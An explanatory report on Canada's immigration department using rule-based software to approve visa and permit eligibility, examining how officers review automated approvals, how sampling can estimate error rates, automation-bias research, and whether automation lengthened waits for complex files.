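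Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, studied how this looks to applicants. They began with IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor-visa model and the National Research Council's review. Using ADMAPS, a framework for analysing public-sector algorithms, they sorted what they found into bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. IRCC refers to bias testing, audit trails and override logs but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. The researchers conclude that many of IRCC's claims about fairness and safeguards are "internally asserted but externally unverifiable".

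They then collected 3,227 posts, dated June 2021 to September 2025, from five Reddit communities devoted to Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, leaving out those that fitted none. The researchers closely analysed the three clusters specifically about visitor visas, which contained some 160 posts, or about 5 per cent of the collection.

In one of the three clusters, people tried to understand why IRCC had refused an application and how to improve the next one. One user said a friend had been refused a transit visa for insufficient funds after declaring C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. That user's question became the paper's title. Another cluster was about waiting times. The third was about when and how to apply. For example, an Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether the whole family should apply together and how large a bank balance to show.

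Das and colleagues compare the posts with the official documents and identify three asymmetries. The epistemic asymmetry is that IRCC and its reviewers can interpret the model, while applicants must guess the criteria from other people's results. The jurisdictional asymmetry is that IRCC presents a uniform procedure, while applicants believe their treatment depends on their nationality, travel history and place of application. This belief has some basis, since the model began with separate rules for China and India. The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns waiting, uncertainty and their effects on families. IRCC rates the system's impact as moderate and reversible, but one pregnant woman's parents were refused visas when she needed their help before her due date in November.

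The study's evidence on officers is weak. Reddit users are self-selected, the collection omits deleted posts, and the researchers do not claim that the posts represent applicants in general. They did not observe any officers or find out which tier any application was in. People mostly wrote about refusals, delays and how to apply, so the posts reveal little about approvals that went smoothly. At least one quoted post about delay seems to concern a work permit, and vague refusal letters would frustrate applicants even if IRCC used no software. The study does support the argument about secrecy by showing that IRCC's published documents leave applicants guessing. It also complicates the department's reason for that secrecy, because Das and colleagues warn that people who have to guess at the criteria may misrepresent their circumstances to fit them.

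### What the critics would change

Molnar, the harshest critic of IRCC's approach, told Daily Hive that automated immigration decisions in Canada look "more like an experiment on vulnerable populations" than a fair reform. Tao wants Parliament to add procedural protections for automated decisions to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act because he considers the Treasury Board's Directive too weak to restrain departments.

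Bellissimo is much warmer towards the technology. He commends IRCC for modernizing and calls its overall approach to AI cautious. He told Daily Hive that automation had shortened processing times and let officers concentrate on complex cases. But in the same interview, he described a refusal whose reasons carried exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and he doubted that anyone had reviewed it. The match gives some support to his doubt, but an officer who read the file first and then saved the decision and reasons together could also have produced it. Bellissimo Law Group's brief to Parliament recommends laws requiring transparent triage and decision trees, along with external audits backed by enforcement powers. Those measures would expose the software to scrutiny without requiring officers to assess eligibility again on every file.

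Ziaie Moayyed told Mach that generic refusals result from pressure on officers to process applications faster, as well as from the technology. If she is right, abolishing automatic approvals could make generic refusals more common unless IRCC also hired more officers. In the Chinese caseload that Bellissimo describes, the same staff would have had to assess eligibility on up to 55,000 more files.

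## The case for checking the system instead of each file

Reassessing eligibility on every approved file would use up most of the time that automation saves, so another option is to check the software instead of each approval. IRCC would test the software before launch, make senior people answerable for its rules, have officers re-decide a sample of its approvals, and have a person fully reconsider any refusal if the applicant asked. IRCC already does part of this, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the checks can prove.

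### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes the best-known argument for checking systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the policies assume people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

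His second criticism follows from the first. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because it reassures the public without fixing anything. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame an overseer who had little chance of preventing the harm. At IRCC, the officer's signature could do some damage in this way, because people who hear that an officer decides every visa may not think to ask how often the software is wrong about eligibility.

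Green has since repeated the practical side of this argument, telling the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was talking about decisions to ban Gmail accounts, but visa officers are also short of time. According to figures Ziaie Moayyed cites, they have under two minutes for each temporary-residence application. In its 2026 AI strategy, IRCC takes the opposite approach to Green's and promises human oversight at every step.

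Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. An internal audit without public review would therefore fall well short of Green's proposal, even if the department sampled its results diligently.

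### Who approves the rules

IRCC's own review resembles the first stage. In its public account of the tools, IRCC says that lawyers examine the rules for problems under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy specialists compare them with Treasury Board practice, migration officers judge whether the rules are relevant to the programme, and data analysts check that they group applications sensibly. IRCC reviews the rules for the work-permit tools again at regular intervals. A committee of senior executives is the main oversight body, according to the 2026 briefing note.

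For the original China and India models, a Director General formally approved the officer rules. Nalbandian reports that this official then became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued. This partly addresses Green's worry about blame, because the person who approved a bad rule is responsible for it, rather than the officer who signed the visa.

Reviewers outside IRCC have also examined some of the models, but they work for the same government. The National Research Council reviewed the visitor-visa model, and Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, reviewed the visitor-record model, according to the catalogue entry for IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Visitor Record Applications*. Nalbandian describes the National Research Council's review as effectively the government assessing itself and recommends using an external body with no stake in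 the result.

IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* shows how such a review can improve the plan for monitoring a model. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, worked from documents that IRCC supplied. They called the model highly accurate and had no significant concerns about its use, but they found that IRCC had not made clear who would audit it after launch, or how officers would be trained not to rely too heavily on its output. IRCC responded by defining those responsibilities and assigning a branch to propose remedies if the data suggested that people were abusing the programme. The review did not test whether the monitoring worked.

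None of this amounts to Green's second stage. IRCC publishes impact assessments and some reviews, but the public does not approve a model before launch. Even if the rules stay secret, Parliament or an independent board could debate how many mistaken approvals are acceptable and how many files officers should re-decide.

### How IRCC samples its approvals

Nalbandian's account of the China and India pilot describes the sampling most fully. Visa officers decide a random tenth of each day's Tier 1 files without knowing that the software has approved eligibility, and IRCC compares their findings with the software's. The software has approved every file in the sample, so a disagreement means the officer found the applicant ineligible. IRCC's target is 99 per cent agreement, and the pilot met it from its launch in 2018 until at least 19 February 2020. The department also counts how many files enter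 each tier every day, which helps it notice if the system malfunctions.

If officers agreed with the software on exactly 99 per cent of files, a one-tenth sample of the 55,000 Chinese approvals would contain 55 disagreements in 5,500 files. The other 49,500 files would contain about 495 more approvals that an officer would have rejected. Sampling is meant to measure how often such approvals occur and to find out why, and it would leave those 495 in place.

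When the software and an officer disagree, the software is not necessarily wrong. Officers can reasonably differ about someone like the teacher from Chengdu who has retired and sold her flat. Suppose two officers each refuse 1 per cent of the same files, but never the same applicant. They agree with each other 98 per cent of the time, while software that approves everyone agrees with each of them 99 per cent of the time. IRCC could find out how much of the disagreement reflects differences between officers by giving some files to two officers independently. Even perfect agreement between the software and officers would show only that the software decides as they do.

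IRCC has published less detail about sampling in other programmes. For working-holiday permits, IRCC selects a random sample of files twice a week, and processing staff assess them fully by hand. IRCC does not say how large the sample is or whether the staff know that the software has approved the files. Its analysts produce weekly statistics, which may become fortnightly or monthly after three months if the results are good. For work permits inside Canada, IRCC says only that it has an "ongoing" process to monitor whether officers make the same positive findings as the tools.

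IRCC told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that "a certain percentage" of visitor visa approvals go to full human review, but did not give the figure. The 99 per cent result predates both the rules IRCC introduced in January 2022 and the model for the rest of the world, so it is not evidence about either.

Fully re-deciding a random sample of files can still be worth more than a quick look at every file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software approves 100,000 applicants, 1,000 of them by mistake, and officers overturn one mistaken approval in ten during the admissibility check, or 100 in all. Officers who carefully re-decided a random 10,000 files would also find about 100 mistakes, but IRCC would then know that the error rate was about 1 per cent and could look for the rules responsible. For the work-permit tools, IRCC records which version of the system made each decision,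 so it could also go back to earlier approvals by a faulty version.

The sample could also supply the evidence that Green wants about human oversight. Where the blind officers disagreed with the software, IRCC could send the files, unmarked, to other officers for the usual admissibility check. The share those officers overturned would be a direct estimate of what share of mistaken approvals the final review catches.

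### What 300 files without a disagreement can prove

Suppose, again with invented figures, that officers re-decide 300 automatically approved files blind and agree with the software on all of them. It would be natural to conclude that the software makes almost no mistakes. But if the true error rate is *e*, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains no mistakes is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of files contain errors, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The usual convention is to rule out only error rates that would produce an error-free sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining rate is the 95 per cent upper bound. For error-free samples of more than about 30 files, it is close to 3 divided by the number of files sampled. With 300 files, the upper bound is about 1 per cent, so a batch of 100,000 approvals could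 still contain about 1,000 errors.

| Files re-decided, with no disagreements | Error rate could still be about | Possible errors in 100,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true number could be zero. It also depends on how IRCC chooses the files and what the officers know.

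Random selection matters because errors may cluster in one group. Suppose 90,000 of the approvals come from a long-established group of travellers with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and 10,000 come from a new group with a rate of 10 per cent, for a total of 1,090 errors. If an office takes all 300 files from the established group, perhaps because they are quicker to process, it has a 74 per cent chance of finding no errors. If it takes 300 files at random from the whole batch, the chance is about 4 per cent.

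The officers also need to review the sample without knowing the software's finding. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some people who know the finding will accept it. If knowing it made officers miss half of the mistakes, a clean sample of 300 would rule out only error rates above about 2 per cent, and the number of possible errors would double to 2,000. Hiding the finding solves this problem, but officers may be slightly too strict if they assume that the software did not approve these files.

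A sample that is large enough overall may be far too small for one nationality. If a country accounts for 2 per cent of approvals, a random sample of 300 will include about six of its applicants. Even if none of those six files shows a disagreement, the error rate for that country could be as high as 39 per cent. The overall agreement rate may not show the problem either. If 30 per cent of that country's approvals and 0.3 per cent of everyone else's were mistaken, overall agreement would still be about 99.1 per cent, above IRCC's target.

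If IRCC still samples one in ten automatic approvals, it gets plenty of files from China and India. But a sample of 300 files from one country requires 3,000 approvals, which could take years where there are fewer applicants, and the older results would be less useful if the rules changed in the meantime. IRCC could fix this by sampling a larger share of files from countries with fewer applicants, as long as it weighted the results when calculating the overall rate.

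Programmes need separate samples for the same reason. IRCC's list of its tools includes models for tourists, spouses and sponsors of refugees, who have to prove different things, so good results for returning tourists from China are not evidence that software can identify a genuine marriage. Even the working-holiday model applies different requirements to each participating country. *Canada Unveils New Automated System to Speed Up Study Permit Extensions*, an article by the immigration consultancy GetGIS, reports that audits of the newer study-permit extension model will look for inconsistencies across demographic groups. Those results would be more useful than a single agreement rate if IRCC released them with the number of files behind each one.

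A sample of approvals, however large, cannot show harm to applicants whose files the software leaves to officers, such as slower processing, which IRCC promised to monitor after the Auditor General's 2023 audit.

### Reconsideration on request

Letting applicants request a full human reconsideration is meant to cover the individual cases that sampling misses. It would work best if a different officer decided the whole application again from the start, without seeing the software's result or relying on the first officer's conclusion. IRCC told New Canadian Media that refused applicants can request reconsideration, so some version of this already exists.

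Reconsideration by an officer is a safeguard suited to software that refuses people. At IRCC, officers make every refusal, so a second officer would mostly be checking the first. The software's own mistakes are wrongful approvals, which nobody will ask the department to reconsider. Reconsideration may help an applicant who suspects that an officer held the lack of an automatic approval against her, but it does not make the automatic approvals more accurate.

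Green also criticises policies that rely on human review on request, so his work does not support this part of the proposal. People can request review only if they know they can ask and have the time and confidence to do it. A correct decision next month may also be of little use to someone whose sister's wedding is next week. IRCC could learn from the refusals it reverses, but the people who request review are not a random sample of refused applicants, let alone of all applicants.

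### What an average owes to one person

Critics of system-level checking object that the state owes fairness to each applicant. In its brief to Parliament, Bellissimo Law Group calls individualized decision-making the "foundational pillar" of fair immigration decisions. If an officer misreads a mother's bank statement and refuses her a visa, the department still owes her a proper reading of it, even if it gets 99 files in 100 right.

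The objection is correct about refusals, but sampling would replace individual checking only for automatic findings of eligibility, which favour the applicant. Individual review also does not guarantee a correct decision. If officers who glance at approved files catch one mistake in ten, the applicants in the other nine cases have a personal decision-maker in name only, even though an officer signed each file.

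This reply is weaker when a mistaken approval hurts the person who receives it. Visitors must establish both when they apply for a visa and when they seek to enter Canada that they will leave on time. A traveller whom the software wrongly approved could therefore pay for a flight and be turned back at the airport, which would cost her more than a refusal at home.

The sample also treats similar people differently. The software may approve two applicants with the same weak evidence, but if one file falls into the random tenth, an officer may find that applicant ineligible while the other gets a visa. The refused applicant has had a full human assessment, and both had the same chance of selection, but she could fairly say that she would have received a visa if her file had not been picked to test the software.

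IRCC's work-permit document states that each application "continues to receive an individualized assessment", and the department does not claim that sampling can replace that assessment. To defend sampling as the main safeguard, IRCC would have to either stop claiming that it individually assesses eligibility in the approved files outside the sample, or argue that software makes an individual assessment when it compares one person's data with fixed rules.

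## Do officers reconsider the eligibility approval?

An officer could still assess every approved applicant individually by reconsidering eligibility before signing. Outsiders cannot tell directly whether officers do this, because IRCC has not published how many approvals its officers reconsider or overturn. The indirect evidence consists of IRCC's instructions, a few figures on how long officers spend, and experiments on officials elsewhere.

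An officer can reconsider an approval without overturning it, by rereading the evidence and agreeing with the software. Records of overturns would not include these reviews.

### What IRCC tells officers

Das and colleagues report that, for visitor visas, officers may reconsider eligibility if they come across information that affects it. This leaves open whether anyone looks for such information.

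The instructions for work permits inside Canada seem stricter. IRCC requires officers to review all relevant information in the file, and trains them never to let the software's output replace their own assessment of the application. Read literally, these instructions would require officers to decide eligibility again every time. But in the same document, IRCC promises "a full assessment by officers" for applications the tools do not approve, while approved ones go to an officer "to screen for admissibility and render the final decision". The tools would save little time if officers fully assessed both groups, so "relevant" probably means relevant to what the officer still has to decide.

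A post-graduation work permit generally requires full-time study. A graduate applying for one might have a transcript that shows a term in which she took only one course. That could make her ineligible, but it does not suggest a crime, a security risk or a lie. An officer who thinks of the task as an admissibility check could reasonably skip the transcript and still believe they had reviewed everything relevant.

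IRCC's public explanation of its tools supports the narrower reading. IRCC says the software determines "whether a full officer review is required", and that staff routinely compare the tools' results with applications that received a full human review. On this description, routine files do not get a full review.

IRCC gave New Canadian Media a different account, saying that its automated tools do not make or alter decisions. If that were so, an officer would have to decide eligibility on every file. But on its website, the department describes tools that make "decisions to approve all or part of the application", which fits its other documents much better.

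The table shows how the information given to officers varies between programmes.

| Programme | What officers learn about the software's work | What IRCC asks of them on approved files |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from outside Canada | Neither the rules nor the analysis | Check admissibility; may revisit eligibility if they find information that affects it |
| Work permits inside Canada | The triage result, beside key facts from the application | Check admissibility; review all relevant information in the file |
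| International Experience Canada | A user manual that leaves out the triage rules | Check admissibility by hand |

For the work permits, IRCC sends the approval straight to its case management system. The spreadsheet officers receive saves them from searching that system for the key facts. They can still open the supporting documents, and IRCC says they do, but the spreadsheet makes it easier to rely only on the facts someone else has selected.

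### What hiding the analysis prevents

IRCC has a good reason to keep the software's analysis from officers. An officer who reads that an applicant is low-risk because she has travelled before may look for evidence that confirms it. According to IRCC's response to the peer review, the department leaves the triage rules out of the International Experience Canada manual to reduce automation bias, so preventing fraud is not its only reason for secrecy.

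However, officers who do not know what a finding was based on cannot easily tell whether new information affects it. The teacher from Chengdu who has retired and sold her flat is an example. If the officer could see that the software had relied on her earlier visit, the officer would know that the approval took no account of her letter. Without that explanation, the officer might assume that the software had already checked the letter and found nothing wrong.

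That assumption would be understandable. In the work-permit assessment, IRCC reports that its tools analyse some unstructured data, a category that covers audio and text files, but it does not identify the documents. An officer who knows that the software analyses some text therefore cannot tell whether it has analysed a particular letter.

Officers who cannot see the rules will also find it hard to notice a faulty one. Suppose a rule counts any earlier Canadian visa in an applicant's favour, even if the applicant overstayed it. An officer might notice one approved overstayer and treat the case as a one-off. Someone who could read the rule would see that it affected every applicant with the same history. Users of IRCC's work-permit tools can send feedback, but they can report only the strange result, not the rule that produced it.

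IRCC could give officers the analysis after they had recorded their own view of eligibility. This would protect their independence, but it would require them to assess eligibility on every file, which is the work automation is supposed to save. It would take less work to give officers a list of what the software had not checked, such as "employment letter not read", so that they would know where to look without being told what to conclude. The list might help a fraudster if it leaked, though IRCC already trusts some of its migration officers to review the rules themselves.

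### The warning about working-holiday permits

Officers can still know that the software approved an applicant's eligibility even when its rules are hidden from them. According to IRCC's summary, Global Affairs Canada's data scientists warned in their review of the International Experience Canada model that officers who know of the approval may be less strict in the admissibility assessment and the final decision.

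Beyond the complaint that officers skip eligibility, the reviewers thought the software's approval might also weaken the admissibility check, which IRCC's defence depends on officers doing properly. For instance, if an applicant mentions an old arrest without saying how the case ended, an officer who regards the file as routine may be less inclined to ask for the court record.

The reviewers did not watch officers decide files, so they identified a risk but did not measure it. IRCC replied that it was already taking several precautions, including the manual that leaves out the rules. It had trained a small group of staff who tested the tool, and had given the whole processing team a recorded online session before the launch on 7 November 2023. It also pointed to its twice-weekly quality-assurance sample.

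These measures only partly address the warning. An approval can sway officers even if they don't know the rule behind it. Training may make them more careful, but IRCC's response includes no evidence that it did. The random sample tests whether staff who assess a whole application agree with the software, not how strict other officers are when they check only admissibility.

IRCC could test that with records it should already have. Because the sample is random, its applicants should be about as likely to be inadmissible as the other applicants the software approved. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff find 1 per cent of the sampled applicants inadmissible, while officers doing the ordinary check find 0.6 per cent. If the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the ordinary check would be missing about four in ten of the inadmissible applicants that a full assessment finds. The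 comparison could not show whether officers missed them because they were too trusting or because they read fewer documents.

### How long officers spend on a file

The claim that officers spend under two minutes on each application comes from Ziaie Moayyed, who cited internal IRCC figures to New Canadian Media. The article does not identify the figures or say when IRCC collected them. They concern temporary-residence applications in general. In the article, these include visitor visas, study permits and super visas (long-stay visas for parents and grandparents). The two-minute figure therefore covers both files where software has approved eligibility and files where an officer has to decide it. It is also unclear whether the figure is an average and which steps it includes.

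A more useful source, a Government of Canada presentation on the China pilot, reports that Tier 1 files became 87 per cent faster to process. It also gives six processing times for different groups of files before and after the model's introduction, including 6 minutes 48 seconds and 52 seconds. The second of these is 87 per cent shorter than the first, and no other pair of times on the slide produces that figure. It therefore most likely took 6 minutes 48 seconds to process a low-risk file before the model and 52 seconds to process a Tier 1 file with it.

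The "87% faster" in IRCC's later public statements probably also came from this. If so, it refers to the time taken per file and doesn't mean that officers got through 87 per cent more files an hour.

It is less clear what officers did in those 52 seconds. The presentation refers to processing, which suggests all of an officer's work on the file. If so, the officer checked admissibility, dealt with anything unusual and signed in that time. That is long enough to look at database results and perhaps a short letter, but hardly enough to study bank statements, an itinerary and a family-information form.

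In its 2022 briefing for a parliamentary committee, however, IRCC applied the 87 per cent figure to the eligibility assessment alone. In that case, the quality-assurance sample could account for most of the 52-second average. If officers spent the old 6 minutes 48 seconds on each of a tenth of the files, those files would add 41 seconds to the average, leaving about 12 seconds for each of the others.

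On either reading, officers in the pilot cannot have been repeating the old assessment on most Tier 1 files, though they could have done so on a few. If 5 per cent of files had received the full 6 minutes 48 seconds and the rest about 33 seconds each, the average would still have been 52 seconds. The timings are therefore consistent with IRCC's claim that officers revisit eligibility when something catches their attention, but not with routine reconsideration.

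The pilot's times are hard to reconcile with the two-minute claim, because every time on the slide except the 52 seconds for the automatically approved group is longer than six minutes. In Bellissimo's figures for China, 55,000 of 160,000 applications were in that group. If each of those took 52 seconds and each of the rest took 6 minutes 13 seconds, the next shortest time on the slide, the average would be about 4 minutes 23 seconds. Officers may have become much faster since the pilot, perhaps with Chinook's help, or the internal figures may cover only part of their work.

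Officers also made quick decisions before these tools existed. In a parliamentary exchange in March 2012, a speaker recounted the testimony of Joe Greenholtz, a former immigration officer (openparliament.ca, 2012). Officers who processed visitor visas had told him that they spent an average of five minutes on each. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the full human assessment IRCC replaced may never have been very long.

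### Why nobody can count the overturns

IRCC has a process for logging overrides of the work-permit tools, but no access-to-information request or court affidavit has made public such a log or a count drawn from one.

The records made public so far do not show whether officers reconsider the eligibility approval. Meurrens Law reproduces approval rates for each tier of the visitor-visa model up to 28 January 2020, from an access-to-information release. Like Bellissimo's figures for China, these rates do not show whether the applicants who were not approved failed on eligibility or admissibility. The affidavit in *Ocran*, which brought Chinook to lawyers' attention, concerned a study permit, and IRCC's software does not approve eligibility for a first study permit.

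Lawyers also cannot easily use clients' files to count how often officers overturn automated approvals. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple notation showing whether automated triage played a role. If an officer refused an application for weak ties to the applicant's home country, the officer could have overturned an automated approval or refused a file that the software never approved. Successful applicants rarely request their records, so the count would also miss most approvals that officers left in place.

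Bellissimo's figures suggest that officers rarely overturned automatic approvals in the Chinese caseload. Even if every refusal among the automatically approved files was an overturn, officers overturned no more than about 1 per cent of the approvals. They may have reconsidered others without overturning them, although the timings from the pilot make frequent reconsideration unlikely. For the other programmes, it is unproven that officers rarely overturned approvals.

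The individual errors that become public are a poor guide to how often officers miss errors. According to New Canadian Media, the *Toronto Star* reported in March 2026 that IRCC had refused a permanent-residence applicant after a review assisted by generative AI invented details of her job duties. IRCC says it does not permit officers to use generative AI when deciding applications. If the report is right, the person responsible for the decision missed a machine's mistake. But that case involved different software and a refusal, so it is weak evidence of how officers treat automatic approvals.

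### Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

Meurrens Law suspects that officers who know a file's tier may be "implicitly swayed" by it. Researchers have tested for this kind of influence in other public services, with mixed results.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were given a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and then had to make a decision. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not do so in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias.

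In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction about someone when it matched a stereotype of that person's group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits.

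These null results are good evidence that officials do not find computers uniquely persuasive. They are weaker evidence that officials catch a computer's mistakes, because the comparison was with advice from a human expert, and people who trusted both sources too much would have produced the same result. A visa officer who accepts software's approval as readily as a respected colleague's shows no special bias towards machines, but may still let a mistake through.

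Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging for IRCC. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania with the help of a tool that scored the risk to each child. A technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. The screeners also used other information they had about each family, and they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

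Those screeners and the software were both deciding whether a call deserved an investigation. A visa officer with a Tier 1 file is deciding a different question from the software, so the officer may never come across information that casts doubt on eligibility.

Officers' prior beliefs also matter. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive-policing system. The recommendations either agreed or conflicted with the officers' professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation. Officers tended to follow advice that confirmed what they already thought, and explanations had no detectable effect on their trust. Showing visa officers the software's reasoning might therefore do less harm than IRCC fears and less good than its critics hope. An officer who already thinks returning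 visitors are safe would have little reason to question an approval based on travel history.

Newer studies give little support to the assumption that human review corrects a system's faults. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The participants worked in the private sector, but like visa officers they were deciding which applicants to accept.

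*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in an American court that randomized whether the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail in 1,891 cases. The algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The trial therefore supports keeping a person in charge of a decision, provided that the person actually makes it.

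In all of these studies, people considered the same question as the software. IRCC's officers skip that step for most automatic approvals, so the experiments probably make IRCC's review look better than it is. IRCC could run a closer test by putting eligibility problems into copies of old files and giving them to visa officers. Some officers would check only admissibility, as they do now, while others would also decide eligibility. Within each group, half would see that the software had approved the applicant. IRCC could then compare how many problems the four groups caught, and separate the effect of the narrow task from the effect of seeing the approval.

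### Estimating how many mistakes officers catch

Even if IRCC published its override log, the number of overturns would not show whether officers were paying attention. If software approved a hypothetical 10,000 applicants and officers overturned 10 of the approvals, that 0.1 per cent rate could mean that officers checked carefully and found few errors, or that they barely checked and missed many.

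| Mistaken approvals among 10,000 | Mistakes officers overturn | Share caught | Mistakes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 990 |

The override log would look the same in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, the software is extremely accurate and officers catch every mistake. In the bottom row, one approval in ten is wrong and officers let nearly all the mistakes through.

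IRCC needs an independent estimate of the number of mistakes to tell these cases apart. Suppose other officers re-decide a random 1,000 of the 10,000 files, without knowing what the software or the first officer concluded, and find 20 applicants ineligible. That is 2 per cent, which implies about 200 mistakes in all 10,000 files. The officers who signed the files overturned 10, so the share they caught was

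10 ÷ (10,000 × 20/1,000) = 10 ÷ 200 = 5 per cent,

or somewhere between about 3 and 8 per cent once sampling error is allowed for. This assumes that all 10 overturns were correct. If officers wrongly overturned some good approvals, they caught an even smaller share of the mistakes.

A low share would mean that the department could not rely on officers' power to overturn approvals to catch the software's mistakes. It would not necessarily mean that officers were careless, since an admissibility check may not expose many eligibility mistakes.

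The calculation also counts every disagreement between the software and the blind officer as a mistake by the software, although officers also disagree among themselves. IRCC would therefore have to give the same 1,000 files to a second officer, also working blind. It could then compare how often the software disagrees with either officer to how often the two officers disagree with each other.

Suppose the other officer also finds 20 applicants ineligible, but only 8 of them were rejected by both officers. The two officers then disagree on 24 files, because each has rejected 12 applicants whom the other accepted. The software approved everyone, so its decisions differ from each officer's on only 20 files, which is closer than the officers are to each other.

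The estimated number of mistakes depends on why the officers disagreed on the 24 split files. If all 24 are borderline cases on which reasonable officers differ, the only clear mistakes are the 8 that both officers found. That implies about 80 mistakes in the 10,000 files, of which the original officers could have caught as many as 12.5 per cent. If the officers instead disagreed because each overlooked problems that the other noticed, every rejection was correct, and each officer found 8 of the other's 20, or 40 per cent. If each also found 40 per cent of all the mistakes in the sample, there were 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, including some that neither noticed. That implies about 500 mistakes in the 10,000 files, of which the original officers caught 2 per cent.

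IRCC could narrow this range by asking experienced officers to review the 24 split files and explain which applicants were clearly ineligible. The extra work would be modest. At the old pace of 6 minutes 48 seconds a file, another officer would take about 113 hours, or three working weeks, to decide all 1,000 files. Rereading the 24 split files would take less than three hours.

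## Does automatic approval disadvantage the files left for officers?

Someone the software wrongly approves usually gains, so any applicants it harms are more likely to be those it does not approve. IRCC says that these people lose nothing, because an officer assesses their applications exactly as before. But they might wait longer if routine files move ahead of theirs, and officers might distrust a file because the software did not approve it. Automatic approval might also be harder to get for people of some nationalities or people Canada has never approved before.

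### Who got faster decisions

The best evidence on waiting comes from *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*, tabled in October 2023 by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which audits federal departments for Parliament. The audit covers eight programmes during 2022. One was for spouses and partners in Canada, where software had been approving eligibility since April 2021. Auditors analysed data from IRCC's case processing system and read a representative sample of 408 backlogged files. The audit left out temporary residence, so it offers no direct evidence about visitor visas.

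The auditors found no fault with IRCC's quality management. According to the full audit, reprinted in IRCC's *Processing Applications for Permanent Resident* (2023), the department had assessed the tool's results as the Directive on Automated Decision-Making required. It had also obtained a peer review, analysed the effects on different groups, and planned to check whether the software reached the same decisions as an officer.

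However, IRCC had expected the tool to be fair to both groups only if the department moved staff to the applications that still needed a full assessment, which would keep waits roughly equal. The auditors found that IRCC neither moved enough staff nor monitored whether the tool was shortening waits for everyone.

| | Software approved eligibility | Officer assessed eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
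| Applications finalized | 67% | 51% |
| Applications left behind | 33% | 49% |

The true gap may be larger than 1.8 months. Averages like these normally cover only finished applications. If these do, they leave out almost half of the files that officers assessed in full, and those are probably the slow ones.

However, the gap does not measure how much the tool delayed anyone, because the auditors compared the two groups with each other, not with similar applicants before the launch. Complicated applications presumably took longer before 2021 as well. Average times for all family programmes fell from 13 months in January 2022 to 10 in December, so both groups may have been getting faster decisions. A witness from the Auditor General's office likewise described an unequal benefit, testifying in December 2023 that only applicants who met the tool's criteria had benefited from faster processing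 because IRCC had not yet shifted resources to the others (openparliament.ca, 2023).

One finding suggests that some people lost time. IRCC knew it was finalizing the automatically approved applications sooner to meet higher admission targets, while the others fell behind. Canada plans how many permanent residents it will admit each year. IRCC's *Processing Times and Service Delivery* (2025) explains that when more people are waiting than there are places, the queue and the waits grow.

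Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 applicants with routine files and 600 with complex files all qualify, but there are only 1,000 places this year. If IRCC admits them in order of arrival, about 500 from each group get in. If software speeds up the routine files, all 600 routine applicants may get in first, leaving 400 places for the complex group. About 100 people with complex files who would have been admitted this year then wait until next year. Hiring more officers would not create more places. To even out the waits, IRCC would have to finish more of the complex files this year and let some routine applicants wait longer.

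In *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023), its reply to the audit, IRCC maintains that its tools "do not directly increase wait times", because they don't put applications on hold or give routine ones priority. That can be true of the software even if the department's use of it delays people. In the example, nobody puts the complex files on hold, but a hundred applicants still lose their place for the year.

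The same problem need not arise with visitor visas, which have no annual admission target. If automatic approval saves an officer an hour on a returning tourist's application, the officer could spend that hour on someone else's, and both applicants could get an earlier decision.

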